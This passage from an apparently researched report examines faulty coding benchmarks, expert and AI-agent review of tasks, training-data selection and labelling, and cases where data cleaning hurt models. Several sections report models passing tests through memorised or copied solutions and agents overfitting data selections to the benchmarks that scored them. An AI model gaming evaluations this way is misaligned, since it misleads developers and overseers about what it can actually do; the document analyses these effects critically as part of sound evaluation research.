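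They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make diagrams show the types of variables, but the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. Any solution that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven faulty tasks had different problems.

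These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Applying the 59.4% to the whole set would give 297 faulty tasks, which is almost certainly far too many. The engineers examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one of the main reasons for failing. o3 reliably passed most of the other tasks, so their tests accepted at least one solution.

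Some of those 362 tasks could still have the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that they accept a solution that doesn't work. Reviewing failures is a poor way to find such tests, because a wrong solution that they accept doesn't count as a failure. To estimate how many tasks have this fault, OpenAI would have needed to check a random sample of the 362, much as the ImageNet experts checked unflagged photographs.

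If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The projects are public, so the original solutions are often in models' training data, and a model that has memorized one can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. On one task that required a setting called "edit_only" without mentioning it, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the software version that introduced the setting.

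### Engineers and AI agents on the same 286 tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a review of the 731 public tasks, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed.

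In one review, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's programming system, investigated each task several times. They could read the whole project, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task. They formed their own opinions from the description, the tests and the original solution before seeing the automatic analysis. Gao and colleagues took a similar precaution at Duolingo.

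| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks judged broken | 200 of 286 | 249 of 286 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks in which lenient tests were the leading fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, roughly halfway between the two results. The faults were often tiny. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

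The engineers and the agents named overlapping types of fault in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken. The engineers were more likely to report several faults in one task. The largest difference was over lenient tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in about 39 more tasks than the agents did. This may be because the agents spent much of their effort on failed attempts, which reveal tests that are too strict, but to notice a lenient test, a reviewer has to imagine a bad solution that would pass.

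Nobody established which of the disputed tasks were broken, so the engineers may have found 49 more faults or raised 49 more false alarms, and we can't conclude that they are better at finding broken tasks. They judged 87% of the flagged tasks to be broken, but their review included no unflagged tasks to show how often they would object to a sound one. The comparison also didn't separate people from machines, because a researcher made the final decision in the agents' review and the engineers could consult the automatic analysis before choosing a label.

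OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Anyone can check OpenAI's examples, but its stake is a reason to have people outside the company review the disputed tasks. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's own record of past changes, a problem separate from the tasks' descriptions and tests.

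### Why the later reviews found more

The later review found 82 faulty tasks among the 500 that OpenAI released, far more than expected if the developers who screened SWE-bench had each independently caught 80% of the faulty tasks. All three would then have missed only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 rejected tasks had been faulty, that rate would have left no more than about ten faulty tasks among the 540 that passed.

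The three reviewers probably tended to miss the same faulty tasks, because if they had erred independently, each would have had to miss at least 40% of them to let that many through. For example, a test that checks for a function called "get_annotation" seems reasonable to anyone who has just read a solution containing that function. The standard may also have changed, since the developers could rate a fault as minor in 2024 that engineers considered serious in 2026.

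Six reviewers will notice some things that three don't, but if they share the same blind spots, the number of reviewers can't be the main explanation. The models' failures probably helped more. In 2024 a developer had to imagine all the valid ways to solve a task and predict whether the tests would accept them. By 2026 o3 had made 8,832 attempts at the 138 suspect tasks. A fault in the tests is easy to see when a sensible solution fails because the tests require a function with a particular name.

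Running the code also gives evidence that reading it doesn't. The agents that reviewed SWE-Bench Pro could run the tests and look through the project to see whether a programmer could have guessed an unstated requirement. Similarly, the students who audited Humanity's Last Exam solved each question in full, while the original reviewers could stop after five minutes. Both reviews involved producing an answer and comparing it with the recorded one, which is slower than deciding whether the recorded one looks plausible.

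Model failures become less useful for finding faulty tasks as models memorise the tests. GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible tasks, so a filter based on its failures would have missed them. An older model, or one that had never seen the projects, would have been better at detecting them.

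## Experts choosing and labelling training data for language models

The experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam and the coding tasks checked test data, but experts can also influence what a language model learns. They can choose text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They can also write or pick examples for fine-tuning, or label cases for a narrow classifier, such as one that spots misleading adverts. Experts labelling cases for a classifier judge whether each label is right. A web page has no label to check, so someone choosing text for pretraining has to predict which pages will improve the model.

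### Rating web pages for pretraining

For *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers trained models of the same design in the same way on different selections of web pages, so that differences in the models' scores came mainly from the data. A filter, a program that scores every page and keeps the best ones, made each selection. The main measure was CORE, a combined score on tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. These are the results for some of the filters, with models of about a billion parameters:

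| Filter | What it favours | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Pages that resemble a set of good examples | 30.2 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model judges useful for training | 28.6 |
| Basic rules only | Pages without obvious faults | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages with many links from other important pages | 26.1 |

The researchers also tested whether people could identify useful pages. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors volunteered to rate 499 random documents as good or bad material for training a language model. They could look up the tasks the model would have to do. The instructions gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good document and a timetable for a telephone prayer line as a bad one. Three people rated each document, and the majority rating was final.

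These raters were experts in AI, not in the subjects of the documents, so they were as well placed as anyone to predict what would help a model. Yet any two of them agreed only 71% of the time. That is a kappa of about 0.42 if they called half of the documents good, and lower if the split was less even.

Filters that agreed more with the raters didn't produce better models. AskLLM agreed with them most, with an AUROC of about 0.82, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE, while several versions of fastText led to scores above 31. The best and worst versions of fastText both had an AUROC of about 0.73. Agreement with the raters had a weak positive correlation with model scores on one set of multi-step reasoning questions and a weak negative one on a reading-comprehension test.

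The researchers conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents. They suspect people would choose too narrow a range of text. But they didn't train a model on documents people had chosen, so the evidence is indirect.

A yes-or-no rating also doesn't show which of the good documents are better. These filters kept only about the top 15% of documents, so if the raters called 40% good, their ratings couldn't help a filter choose among those. The value of a document also depends on the rest of the collection. A model may learn something from one noodle recipe but probably not from the ten-thousandth, and someone who reads one page at a time can't tell how many similar pages the collection already has.

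People's ideas of quality also affect which examples they choose to train a filter. The best version of fastText learned from instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It led to a CORE score of 41.0 for models with seven billion parameters. Wikipedia articles, which an editor might well have chosen as examples of good writing, led to a score of 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages led to 37.5.

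Adding reputable sources directly had mixed results. The researchers replaced a third of the training text from C4, an older collection of web pages, with material from Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources. The CORE score rose from 23.7 to 25.9. When they did the same with their own best selection of web pages, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

CORE measures general language skills. The researchers say their models are weaker at code and mathematics, and earlier work, they say, found large gains from adding specialised data in those areas. A chemist or a tax lawyer might therefore contribute more by finding specialised text than by rating random web pages.

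Research on images also suggests that doing a task well and choosing data well are different skills. According to *Data Filtering Networks*, a model that recognises objects accurately can select a worse training set than a less accurate model trained on a small amount of high-quality data.

### When better selection improves the final model

Selecting training data can't always raise the best performance a model can reach, whoever selects it. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish acceleration, where the model reaches the same performance with less data, from advancement, where it performs better than it could have with any amount of the original data.

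Selecting training data can provably improve a model only if the training data differ from the cases the model will be used on. With enough data, training without any selection already finds the model with the lowest average error on the training distribution. If the model will be used on that same distribution, no selection can lower its average error further.

Wang and colleagues trained language models on text from seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and code, and gave all seven equal weight in the test. Training on equal amounts from each source gave a perplexity of 19.71 (lower is better). Five published methods for finding a better mixture gave between 19.66 and 20.17, so none clearly improved on equal amounts.

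They also modelled a case in which the training labels followed a slightly different rule from the test labels. Removing examples whose labels conflicted with the test rule improved the model, and adding more training data did not erase the gain. Systematic label errors create this kind of mismatch, so the result fits the earlier finding that random errors often do less harm.

Wang and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before they spend money on selection. They train one model on the unselected data and calculate its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, on both the training data and the target data. Some text is harder to predict than other text whatever the training, so they subtract the same difference for a reference model that has not seen the training data. In the simplest case,

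Δ = |(target loss − training loss) − (target loss − training loss for the reference model)|

Suppose the model's loss is 3.1 on the target and 2.6 on its training data, while the reference model's losses are 2.9 and 2.6. The differences are 0.5 and 0.3, so Δ is 0.2. A value well above zero suggests that selection could help, while one near zero suggests that it would only save time, though a single average can hide some gaps.

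This calculation requires a sample of the target cases, and domain experts often know what those cases look like. The radiologist who examined ChestX-ray14 noticed that most of the collapsed lungs already had chest drains, so the training data didn't match the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Finding such mismatches may be a better use of experts than having them rate documents one by one.

### Small fine-tuning sets and AI agents as curators

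Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples than pretraining, so people can realistically choose every one. In a well-known early case, LIMA, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 selected examples. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) cites LIMA as evidence that a model trained on a small curated set can match models trained on orders of magnitude more data.

If a model trained on a small set of examples chosen by people performs as well as one trained on a much larger set, a small set can be enough. To find out how much the people's choices contributed, researchers have to compare their set with one of the same size chosen another way, such as at random, by an algorithm or by a language model.

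Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, compared training sets of equal size chosen by AI agents, which were general programming systems such as Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had to select 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 questions and answers about images. A fixed program then fine-tuned a model on the selection, tested it on eight benchmarks and showed the agent the scores. Each agent had ten attempts per session.

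Before fine-tuning, the model scored 28.8. After fine-tuning on the whole pool, it scored 37.1.

| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | Average score | Share of the whole pool's gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random, best of ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
| ARDS, a published algorithm | 33.2 | 52% |
| ICONS, a published algorithm | 33.3 | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.2 | 53% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
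| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |

The agents clearly beat random selection, but their advantage over the algorithms is doubtful. Kang and colleagues counted the best score from each agent's session, and the agents had been adjusting their selections to the same eight benchmarks. The health workers who watched their model's test accuracy had a similar advantage. Scores from random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs. If ICONS varied as much, the best of ten runs would average about 33.8, slightly above Claude Code's result, without any change to the method.

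On their own, the agents mostly made small changes. In one ten-attempt session, Claude Code tried a new type of strategy only twice and otherwise mainly adjusted how many examples came from each source. Agents given a list of strategies or research papers behaved in much the same way. Kang and colleagues then required the agents to adapt a published method in every attempt. Under this rule, an agent favoured examples that were difficult for the model and filtered out faulty ones. The resulting selection beat the published algorithms with a tenth as much data.

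The agents were also reliable at routine work, with fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashing for reasons within the agents' control. Average results kept improving up to 50 attempts per session, though longer searches also give an agent more chances to overfit to the benchmarks.

People designed ARDS and ICONS, but nobody using them reads the examples and decides which to keep. We therefore can't tell from the results whether an agent would choose better than a knowledgeable person. A fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts and score their final selections on benchmarks that neither had seen.

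### Lawyers and other specialists at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal, tax and news information, has used specialists in many parts of a model's training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company further trained Qwen3.5, a model with publicly released weights, for professional work.

Much of the specialists' knowledge entered the training data through documents they had already written. A language model read each document and wrote a question that the document could answer. Other models answered the question without seeing the document, and a separate model then compared their answers with the document and selected a better and a worse one. Training on such pairs teaches a model to prefer the better answer. Specialists did not have to check each pair, which saved them time, but a mistake in a document could affect every question based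 on it.

For longer research tasks, specialists took a more direct part by writing the questions and marking guides that separated the essential points of a good answer from the optional ones. Some training pairs required no legal judgement. When asked to research a topic, models sometimes answered from memory and invented their sources, typically about seven web addresses per report. A simple program labelled these answers as worse than ones that began with a search.

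The specialists also raised problems with plans for collecting data and proposed new training tasks. This is an unusually broad role, since experts in Díaz and Smith's review rarely had any say in what a model should learn to predict. Chen and colleagues say that the specialists' ideas led to several datasets and improved others. They published two datasets with specialists as co-authors, one on the final review of contracts and one on legal questions that leave out necessary facts. Both are benchmarks, so they help measure models but don't show that the specialists' training data made the model better.

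Software did better than people at choosing how much of each type of data to include in the first round of training on answer pairs. The developers compared a mixture that people had worked out with one from an automatic search, which trained models on many mixtures and used the results to choose what to try next. The automatic mixture raised the combined score from 0.20 to 0.70.

That score is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a model does badly on even one task. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks, for example, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. The rise from 0.20 to 0.70 doesn't mean the model became three and a half times better. But the automatic mixture also had the highest ordinary average, which included tasks the search had not used. The best mixture for a smaller model would have done worse than the human one on the full-sized model, so the search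 had to include trials at full size, which take a lot of compute.

Chen and colleagues don't present this as a contest between lawyers and software. Engineers usually set the proportions of a training mixture, but knowing which legal questions matter is a different skill.

The finished model averaged 78.5 across all the benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the original Qwen model. Its score rose from 73.3 to 78.4 on legal tasks and from 81.9 to 85.1 on tax, but fell from 43.9 to 39.9 on coding. The gains can't be credited to the specialists alone, because the developers also changed the model's values, gave it more pretraining, taught it to use research tools and trained it by trial and error with automatic rewards. Some of the legal benchmarks also came from Thomson Reuters and its specialists, so the training and test data may both reflect the company's idea of a good answer.

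Chen and colleagues also report more than 3,000 conversations in which specialists compared answers without knowing which system had written them. The specialists preferred the Thomson system to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly on legal questions. But the Thomson system could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the others searched the web. The comparison can help a customer choose a product, but it doesn't show whether better training data or better sources made the difference.

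To isolate what the specialists contributed, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical versions of the model, one with the specialists' questions and marking guides and the other with the same number written by language models. Specialists from outside the company would then judge the answers.

To get consistent judgements from specialists, Chen and colleagues recommend choosing people from the exact field, because a cardiologist can't stand in for a radiologist, or a tax lawyer for a securities lawyer. They also recommend a trial round on varied and difficult cases, in which specialists label alone before they discuss disagreements, and a neutral expert to settle any deadlock. Developers use these labels to check the language models that act as judges. If the specialists share a misconception, a model whose judgements match theirs could repeat it in thousands of decisions.

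### A few hundred borderline adverts

Experts have a more limited task when they label cases for a classifier. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains models to find adverts that break its rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the adverts in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so an expert who labelled 400 at random would probably find only a few.

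Google's method looks for the adverts that a model is most likely to confuse:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large number of adverts as clickbait or harmless.
2. Software groups similar adverts within each category. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one, it finds pairs of very similar adverts with different labels.
3. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the software gives priority to pairs that cover a wider variety of adverts.
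4. The developers use some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it.
5. The improved model labels the adverts again, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured how well experts agreed with each other and with crowd workers on two tasks. Pairs of experts agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41.

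For each task, the researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model. One version of each learned from about 100,000 crowd labels, and the other from roughly 250 to 450 expert labels. The table shows how well the models agreed with the experts, measured by kappa:

| Task and model size | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
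| Easier task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did no better with expert labels, though it needed far fewer of them. The larger model improved a great deal but still agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did. Its gain on the harder task is also uncertain. If the score of 0.38 comes from the roughly 150 adverts set aside for testing, its margin of error is about plus or minus 0.15, which is as large as the gain.

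Krause and Chang say that experts need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, but their own results don't establish that threshold. Experts with a kappa of 0.78 produced the better large model on the harder task, while experts with 0.81 hardly helped the small model on the easier task. The threshold comes from Google's wider experience, which others could judge only if the results were public.

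The comparison also changed several things at once. The expert-labelled adverts were borderline cases, like those in the tests, while the crowd-labelled adverts were mainly ordinary ones. About 40% of the expert-labelled adverts broke the rules, compared with only about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. In Wang and colleagues' terms, choosing borderline adverts closed much of the gap between the crowd-labelled data and the test.

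A hypothetical example shows how much the balance of categories could matter. Suppose a test has 400 clickbait adverts and 600 harmless ones. A model trained mostly on harmless adverts flags 160 of the clickbait adverts and 30 of the harmless ones, for a kappa of 0.38. Lowering its threshold might increase those numbers to 256 and 90. This would raise its kappa to 0.50 without the model learning anything new about clickbait.

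To separate these effects, Google could ask experts to label random adverts, and could fine-tune a model on crowd labels for the same borderline adverts. It already had those crowd labels, since it used them to calculate the 0.59 and 0.41. There is also no test on ordinary traffic. A model good at borderline cases might still raise too many false alarms among the more than 99% of adverts that aren't clickbait. Krause and Chang say that Google's larger models have matched or improved on earlier quality with up to 10,000 times less data, but they give no scores for those models.

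Some separate evidence suggests that choosing difficult cases helps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes a dataset of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers accepted only labellers who agreed with their reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. They mostly gave these labellers convincing wrong solutions, which the current model had rated highly despite their incorrect final answers. Small-scale experiments suggested that this choice improved the resulting model, even though it left the dataset with an unusually large share of wrong solutions.

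Better use of the crowd labels would also make a fairer baseline. Ghiasvand and colleagues train a language model while estimating how reliable each annotator is. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

probability of a label = r × (model's probability) + (1 − r)/K

Here r is the annotator's estimated reliability and K is the number of possible labels. Suppose there are two labels and the model gives a comment a 95% probability of being toxic. The predicted chance that an annotator will label it "toxic" is then about 90% if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only about 55% if it is 0.1. A "not toxic" label from the less reliable annotator changes the model very little, because that label was already fairly likely.

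On three collections with real crowd labels, this method beat the best alternative, such as a majority vote, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It needs only a record of who gave each label, not experts or several labels per item. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built each group of annotators from the most and least reliable workers, who are much easier to tell apart than workers in an ordinary crowd.

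## Cases where cleaning or human feedback made models worse

Cleaning a dataset can lower a model's accuracy as well as raise it. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) measured how often each happens by comparing results before and after common types of cleaning. It used 14 real datasets, including census records, Airbnb listings and brain-wave recordings, and seven kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to combinations of many decision trees.

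In the main experiment, software did all the cleaning:

- For missing values, it filled in the column's average, its most common value or a similar guess. The researchers compared this with deleting the incomplete records.
- For outliers, which are values far from the rest of their column, it substituted a typical value.
- For duplicates, it deleted all but one of the matching records.
- For inconsistencies, such as "US Bank" and "U.S. Bank", it changed every version to the most common one.
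- For wrong labels, it used Cleanlab. Only one dataset had real label errors, so the researchers planted errors in four others by flipping 5% of the labels in one or both categories.

For each combination of dataset, cleaning method and classifier, the researchers randomly split the data into training and test sets 20 times. They used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference across the splits was larger than chance would explain. They also adjusted for the number of tests, because 20 tests of changes that have no effect would produce at least one false positive about 64% of the time.

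| Error type | Comparisons | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Inconsistencies | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| All | 1,204 | 35% | 51% | 14% |

Correcting wrong labels in the training data helped in 17 of 91 comparisons and hurt in 20. The overall result for wrong labels looks better because it includes another 91 comparisons that kept the model the same and corrected only the test labels. That raised the score in 68 of them but didn't improve the model. The comparisons for every other error type except missing values were also split evenly between cleaning the training data and cleaning only the test data.

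The planted errors may also have been easier to correct than real ones. On the dataset with real label errors, which was about clothing, Cleanlab made models worse in nine of 14 comparisons and better in three.

In a smaller experiment, people repaired five of the datasets. They filled in missing values in one, corrected the labels of the clothing data, and wrote rules for finding inconsistencies in the other three. Models trained on the first two did better than models trained on data cleaned by the best automatic method, while the rules made no clear difference. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the human repairs with uncleaned data. Automatic cleaning usually made models worse on the clothing data, so the human corrections could have beaten it without improving on the original labels.

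These and other studies suggest that a correction can harm a model in at least five ways. It can remove good records, thin out rare groups, make the training data cleaner than the data the model is used on, generalise too far from one visible case, or count the same evidence twice.

### Good records removed

Duplicates were the only error type for which cleaning hurt more often than it helped. One method, deleting records that shared a supposedly unique identifier, helped in nine of 56 comparisons and hurt in six. The other, a program called ZeroER, judged whether two records described the same thing without having seen labelled examples of duplicates. It helped in three comparisons and hurt in 19. The researchers checked the records that the software had marked as duplicates and found that many were not. As in the break-even calculation, false alarms can do more damage than the original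 errors.

Flagging more records doesn't always make models worse. Of the three rules used to find outliers, the one that flagged the fewest values, only those more than three standard deviations from the average, usually made no difference. A rule based on the middle half of the values in each column flagged far more, yet it improved the model in 59% of comparisons and made it worse in only 3%. Isolation forest, a method that flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, also flagged many, and made the model worse in 19%.

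People also remove good records. In *Understanding Interactive and Explainable Feedback for Supporting Non-Experts with Data Preparation*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2020) asked 31 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning to improve a model that recognised bulldogs, Yorkshire terriers and Labradors. Participants had 30 minutes to add or delete training images and could retrain the model up to three times.

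Many participants deleted any picture that also contained a person or another dog, even if the right dog was there. When they added pictures, most chose only typical ones, such as a single dog facing the camera. Fifteen participants saw misclassified images outlined in red, and eight of them deleted these images immediately. Some of the images presumably had wrong labels, but others would have been correct examples that the model still had to learn.

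The paper compares four versions of the software that gave participants different feedback. With all four, the models became significantly more accurate than the one participants started with. The paper's summary reports no significant gain in performance, but this refers to differences between the four versions.

How much the models improved depends on the test. On a random tenth of each participant's own images, accuracy started at 56.7% and rose by about 35%, apparently meaning percentage points. On 15 difficult images the researchers picked, it started at 37.7% and rose by 16% to 19%, which is about three images if these are also points. Participants who deleted awkward pictures also removed them from the first test, so part of the larger gain may come from an easier test. Kim and colleagues didn't retrain the models with the deleted pictures restored, so nobody knows how much the deletions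 hurt accuracy.

### Rare groups thinned

Deleting incomplete records reduces the share of any group whose records are more often incomplete. Suppose a dataset has records for 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and that 10% of the men's records and 40% of the women's are incomplete. Deleting those records leaves 8,100 men and 600 women, so the women's share falls from 10% to 6.9%. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) makes the same point about data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and adds that changing the incomplete records can also bias the sample.

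An outlier rule can have a similar effect without deleting anyone. If the middle half of the people in a dataset work between 38 and 42 hours a week, the rule based on that range flags anything below 32 or above 48. Software that replaces flagged values with the average would record a part-time worker on 20 hours as full-time, and the model could no longer learn from that record how part-time workers differ.

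Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, checked whether data errors are more common in some groups than in others. They used five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and compared privileged and disadvantaged groups defined by sex, race or age. The share of missing values differed significantly between the groups in 17 columns, and was higher for the disadvantaged group in 14 of them. They found no such pattern for other errors. In four of six comparisons, Cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels as likely errors.

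They then trained and tested more than 26,000 models to see how automatic cleaning affected fairness. In most cases it made no significant difference. When it did, it made the models less fair more often than it made them fairer.

They measured fairness in two ways, which can conflict. Equal opportunity means the model selects the same share of the deserving people in each group. Predictive parity means the same share of the people it selects in each group are deserving. Suppose a bank's model approves 80 of 100 men who would repay a loan, along with 20 men who wouldn't. It approves 60 of 100 women who would repay and 15 who wouldn't. In both groups, 80% of the approved people repay, so predictive parity holds, but the gap in equal opportunity is 20 points. Now suppose that after cleaning, the model approves 70 of the women who would repay and 30 who wouldn't, while its decisions for men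 stay the same. The gap in equal opportunity shrinks to 10 points, but only 70% of the approved women repay, which creates a 10-point gap in predictive parity.

Guha and colleagues found this conflict in a 2024 extension of the study. Correcting labels tended to improve equal opportunity but worsen predictive parity. Filling in missing values tended to make models less fair when the researchers compared groups by one trait, such as sex, but fairer when they combined two, for example by comparing white men with Black women. Someone who checks only one measure or one pair of groups could therefore approve a harmful change.

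The results on accuracy are harder to interpret. The researchers say that cleaning outliers was very likely to lower accuracy, but write in their summary that cleaning in general was unlikely to. They also tested each cleaned model on cleaned test data and each original model on the original test data. As with the knee X-rays, correcting test labels with Cleanlab can raise accuracy without improving the model. It can also change the fairness measures.

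Nobody could check the corrections against the truth, because the records are anonymous. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, point out that researchers who measure fairness and accuracy on biased data have to assume the results are biased too. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey of data cleaning, still leaves the effect of cleaning on fairness to future research.

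### Training data cleaner than the data in use

Developers can clean the training data once, but new records often arrive with the same faults as before. Suppose a hospital's software enters a zero whenever nobody ordered a blood test. A model trained on the raw records may learn that a zero is a good sign, since doctors saw no reason to test. If someone replaces the zeros in the training data with the average, the model no longer learns this, and may treat a zero in a new patient's record as a dangerously low reading. The accuracies might look like this:

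| | Raw test data | Cleaned test data |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on raw data | 80% | 76% |
| Model trained on cleaned data | 74% | 82% |

Cleaning appears to raise accuracy by six points when the model is tested on cleaned data. But if new patients' records still contain the zeros, accuracy falls by six points when the hospital switches to the new model.

*CleanML* compared models trained on raw data with models trained on cleaned data, but only on cleaned test data, so it couldn't have detected cases where cleaning the training data made a model worse on raw data. It also tested the models trained on cleaned data on both raw and cleaned test data. With outliers, those models did better on the cleaned test data in roughly three out of ten comparisons. This is indirect evidence that dirty incoming data can hurt the performance of a model trained on clean data, but it doesn't show that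 the model would have done better with raw training data.

The usual solution is to clean new records the same way before giving them to the model. Software can apply a rule such as "treat a zero as missing" to every new patient's record, but it can't reproduce corrections that a nurse made one record at a time using her own judgement, unless someone can turn that judgement into a rule.

### Generalising from the case in view

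Some tools let people correct a model's features instead of its data. A feature is an input the model uses, such as whether a film review contains the word "awful". In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether such corrections improve a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

The researchers first showed 100 crowd workers 56 words and asked whether each would help a computer judge reviews. The workers also saw invented scores, presented as a model's results with and without the word. Both the word's meaning and the scores affected the answers, but the meaning had about three times as much influence.

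Next, 25 students and researchers with some training in machine learning worked with a real model, which was trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words one at a time, along with the model's F1 on 100 other reviews with and without each word. They removed about 28 words on average, and the software retrained the model after each removal.

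On the 100 reviews behind the displayed scores, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that participants hadn't used, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall could have been chance (p = 0.23), so the experiment is only weak evidence of harm, but it is good evidence that the visible gain didn't carry over to new reviews.

A change that improves the score on the reviews a participant sees could make the model worse on others. Suppose two of the 100 reviews say "don't waste another minute, go and see it", and the model wrongly labels both negative because of the word "waste". Removing the word corrects both predictions and raises the score. But in thousands of other reviews, "waste" usually appears in phrases such as "a waste of money", and the model can no longer use it to recognize negative reviews. A participant who sees only the score for the 100 reviews and a few examples of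 the word can't compare the two effects.

Wu and colleagues also simulated such decisions 97,200 times with film reviews, Twitter posts and spam emails. On average the changes made no difference. They helped slightly when there were only 500 examples in total for training the model and calculating the displayed scores, and did harm when there were 5,000. Telling a model that "awful" is a negative word helps if it was trained on few reviews, but a model trained on thousands has probably learned this already.

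In one simulated strategy, the user took the text the model had got most badly wrong and changed features until the model got it right. This strategy was no worse than the others, although the researchers had expected it to do the most harm. The simulated user kept a set of changes only after checking its effect on other texts, which may explain the result.

With very little training data, a single change can affect almost every prediction. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues had students without a computing background teach a program to sort a company's emails into five folders. The program started with 50 sorted emails. The students could move emails between folders and add, delete or strengthen the keywords for each folder. The program then found ten unsorted emails that matched the keywords especially well and added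 them to its training data, so a badly chosen keyword could give several emails the wrong label at once.

Keyword feedback made the program more accurate than folder corrections alone did for 18 of the 30 participants with usable records (60%). Thirty coin tosses would produce at least 18 heads about 18% of the time. Individual results ranged from a gain of 45% to a loss of 47%. One participant complained, "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder."

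The keywords weren't the main cause of this instability. Stumpf and colleagues retrained one participant's program without keyword feedback, adding one correctly sorted email at a time. After 50 emails, the program recognised many of those that belonged in the "Systems" folder, but after the 51st it recognised almost none. Its accuracy improved steadily only after about 70 emails. All the other participants' programs went through a similar unstable period. A person who makes a sensible correction during this period may see the program get worse and wrongly conclude that the correction was bad.

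### Counting the same evidence twice

When people see what a model has learned before they give feedback, part of their feedback repeats it. Software that treats the repeated part as new information counts the same evidence twice. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem and proposes a correction.

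They assume that people combine what the software shows them with what they already know, following the rules of probability. The software can then work backwards to the person's own contribution. It is simplest to use odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

strength of the person's own evidence = odds the person gives / odds the software showed

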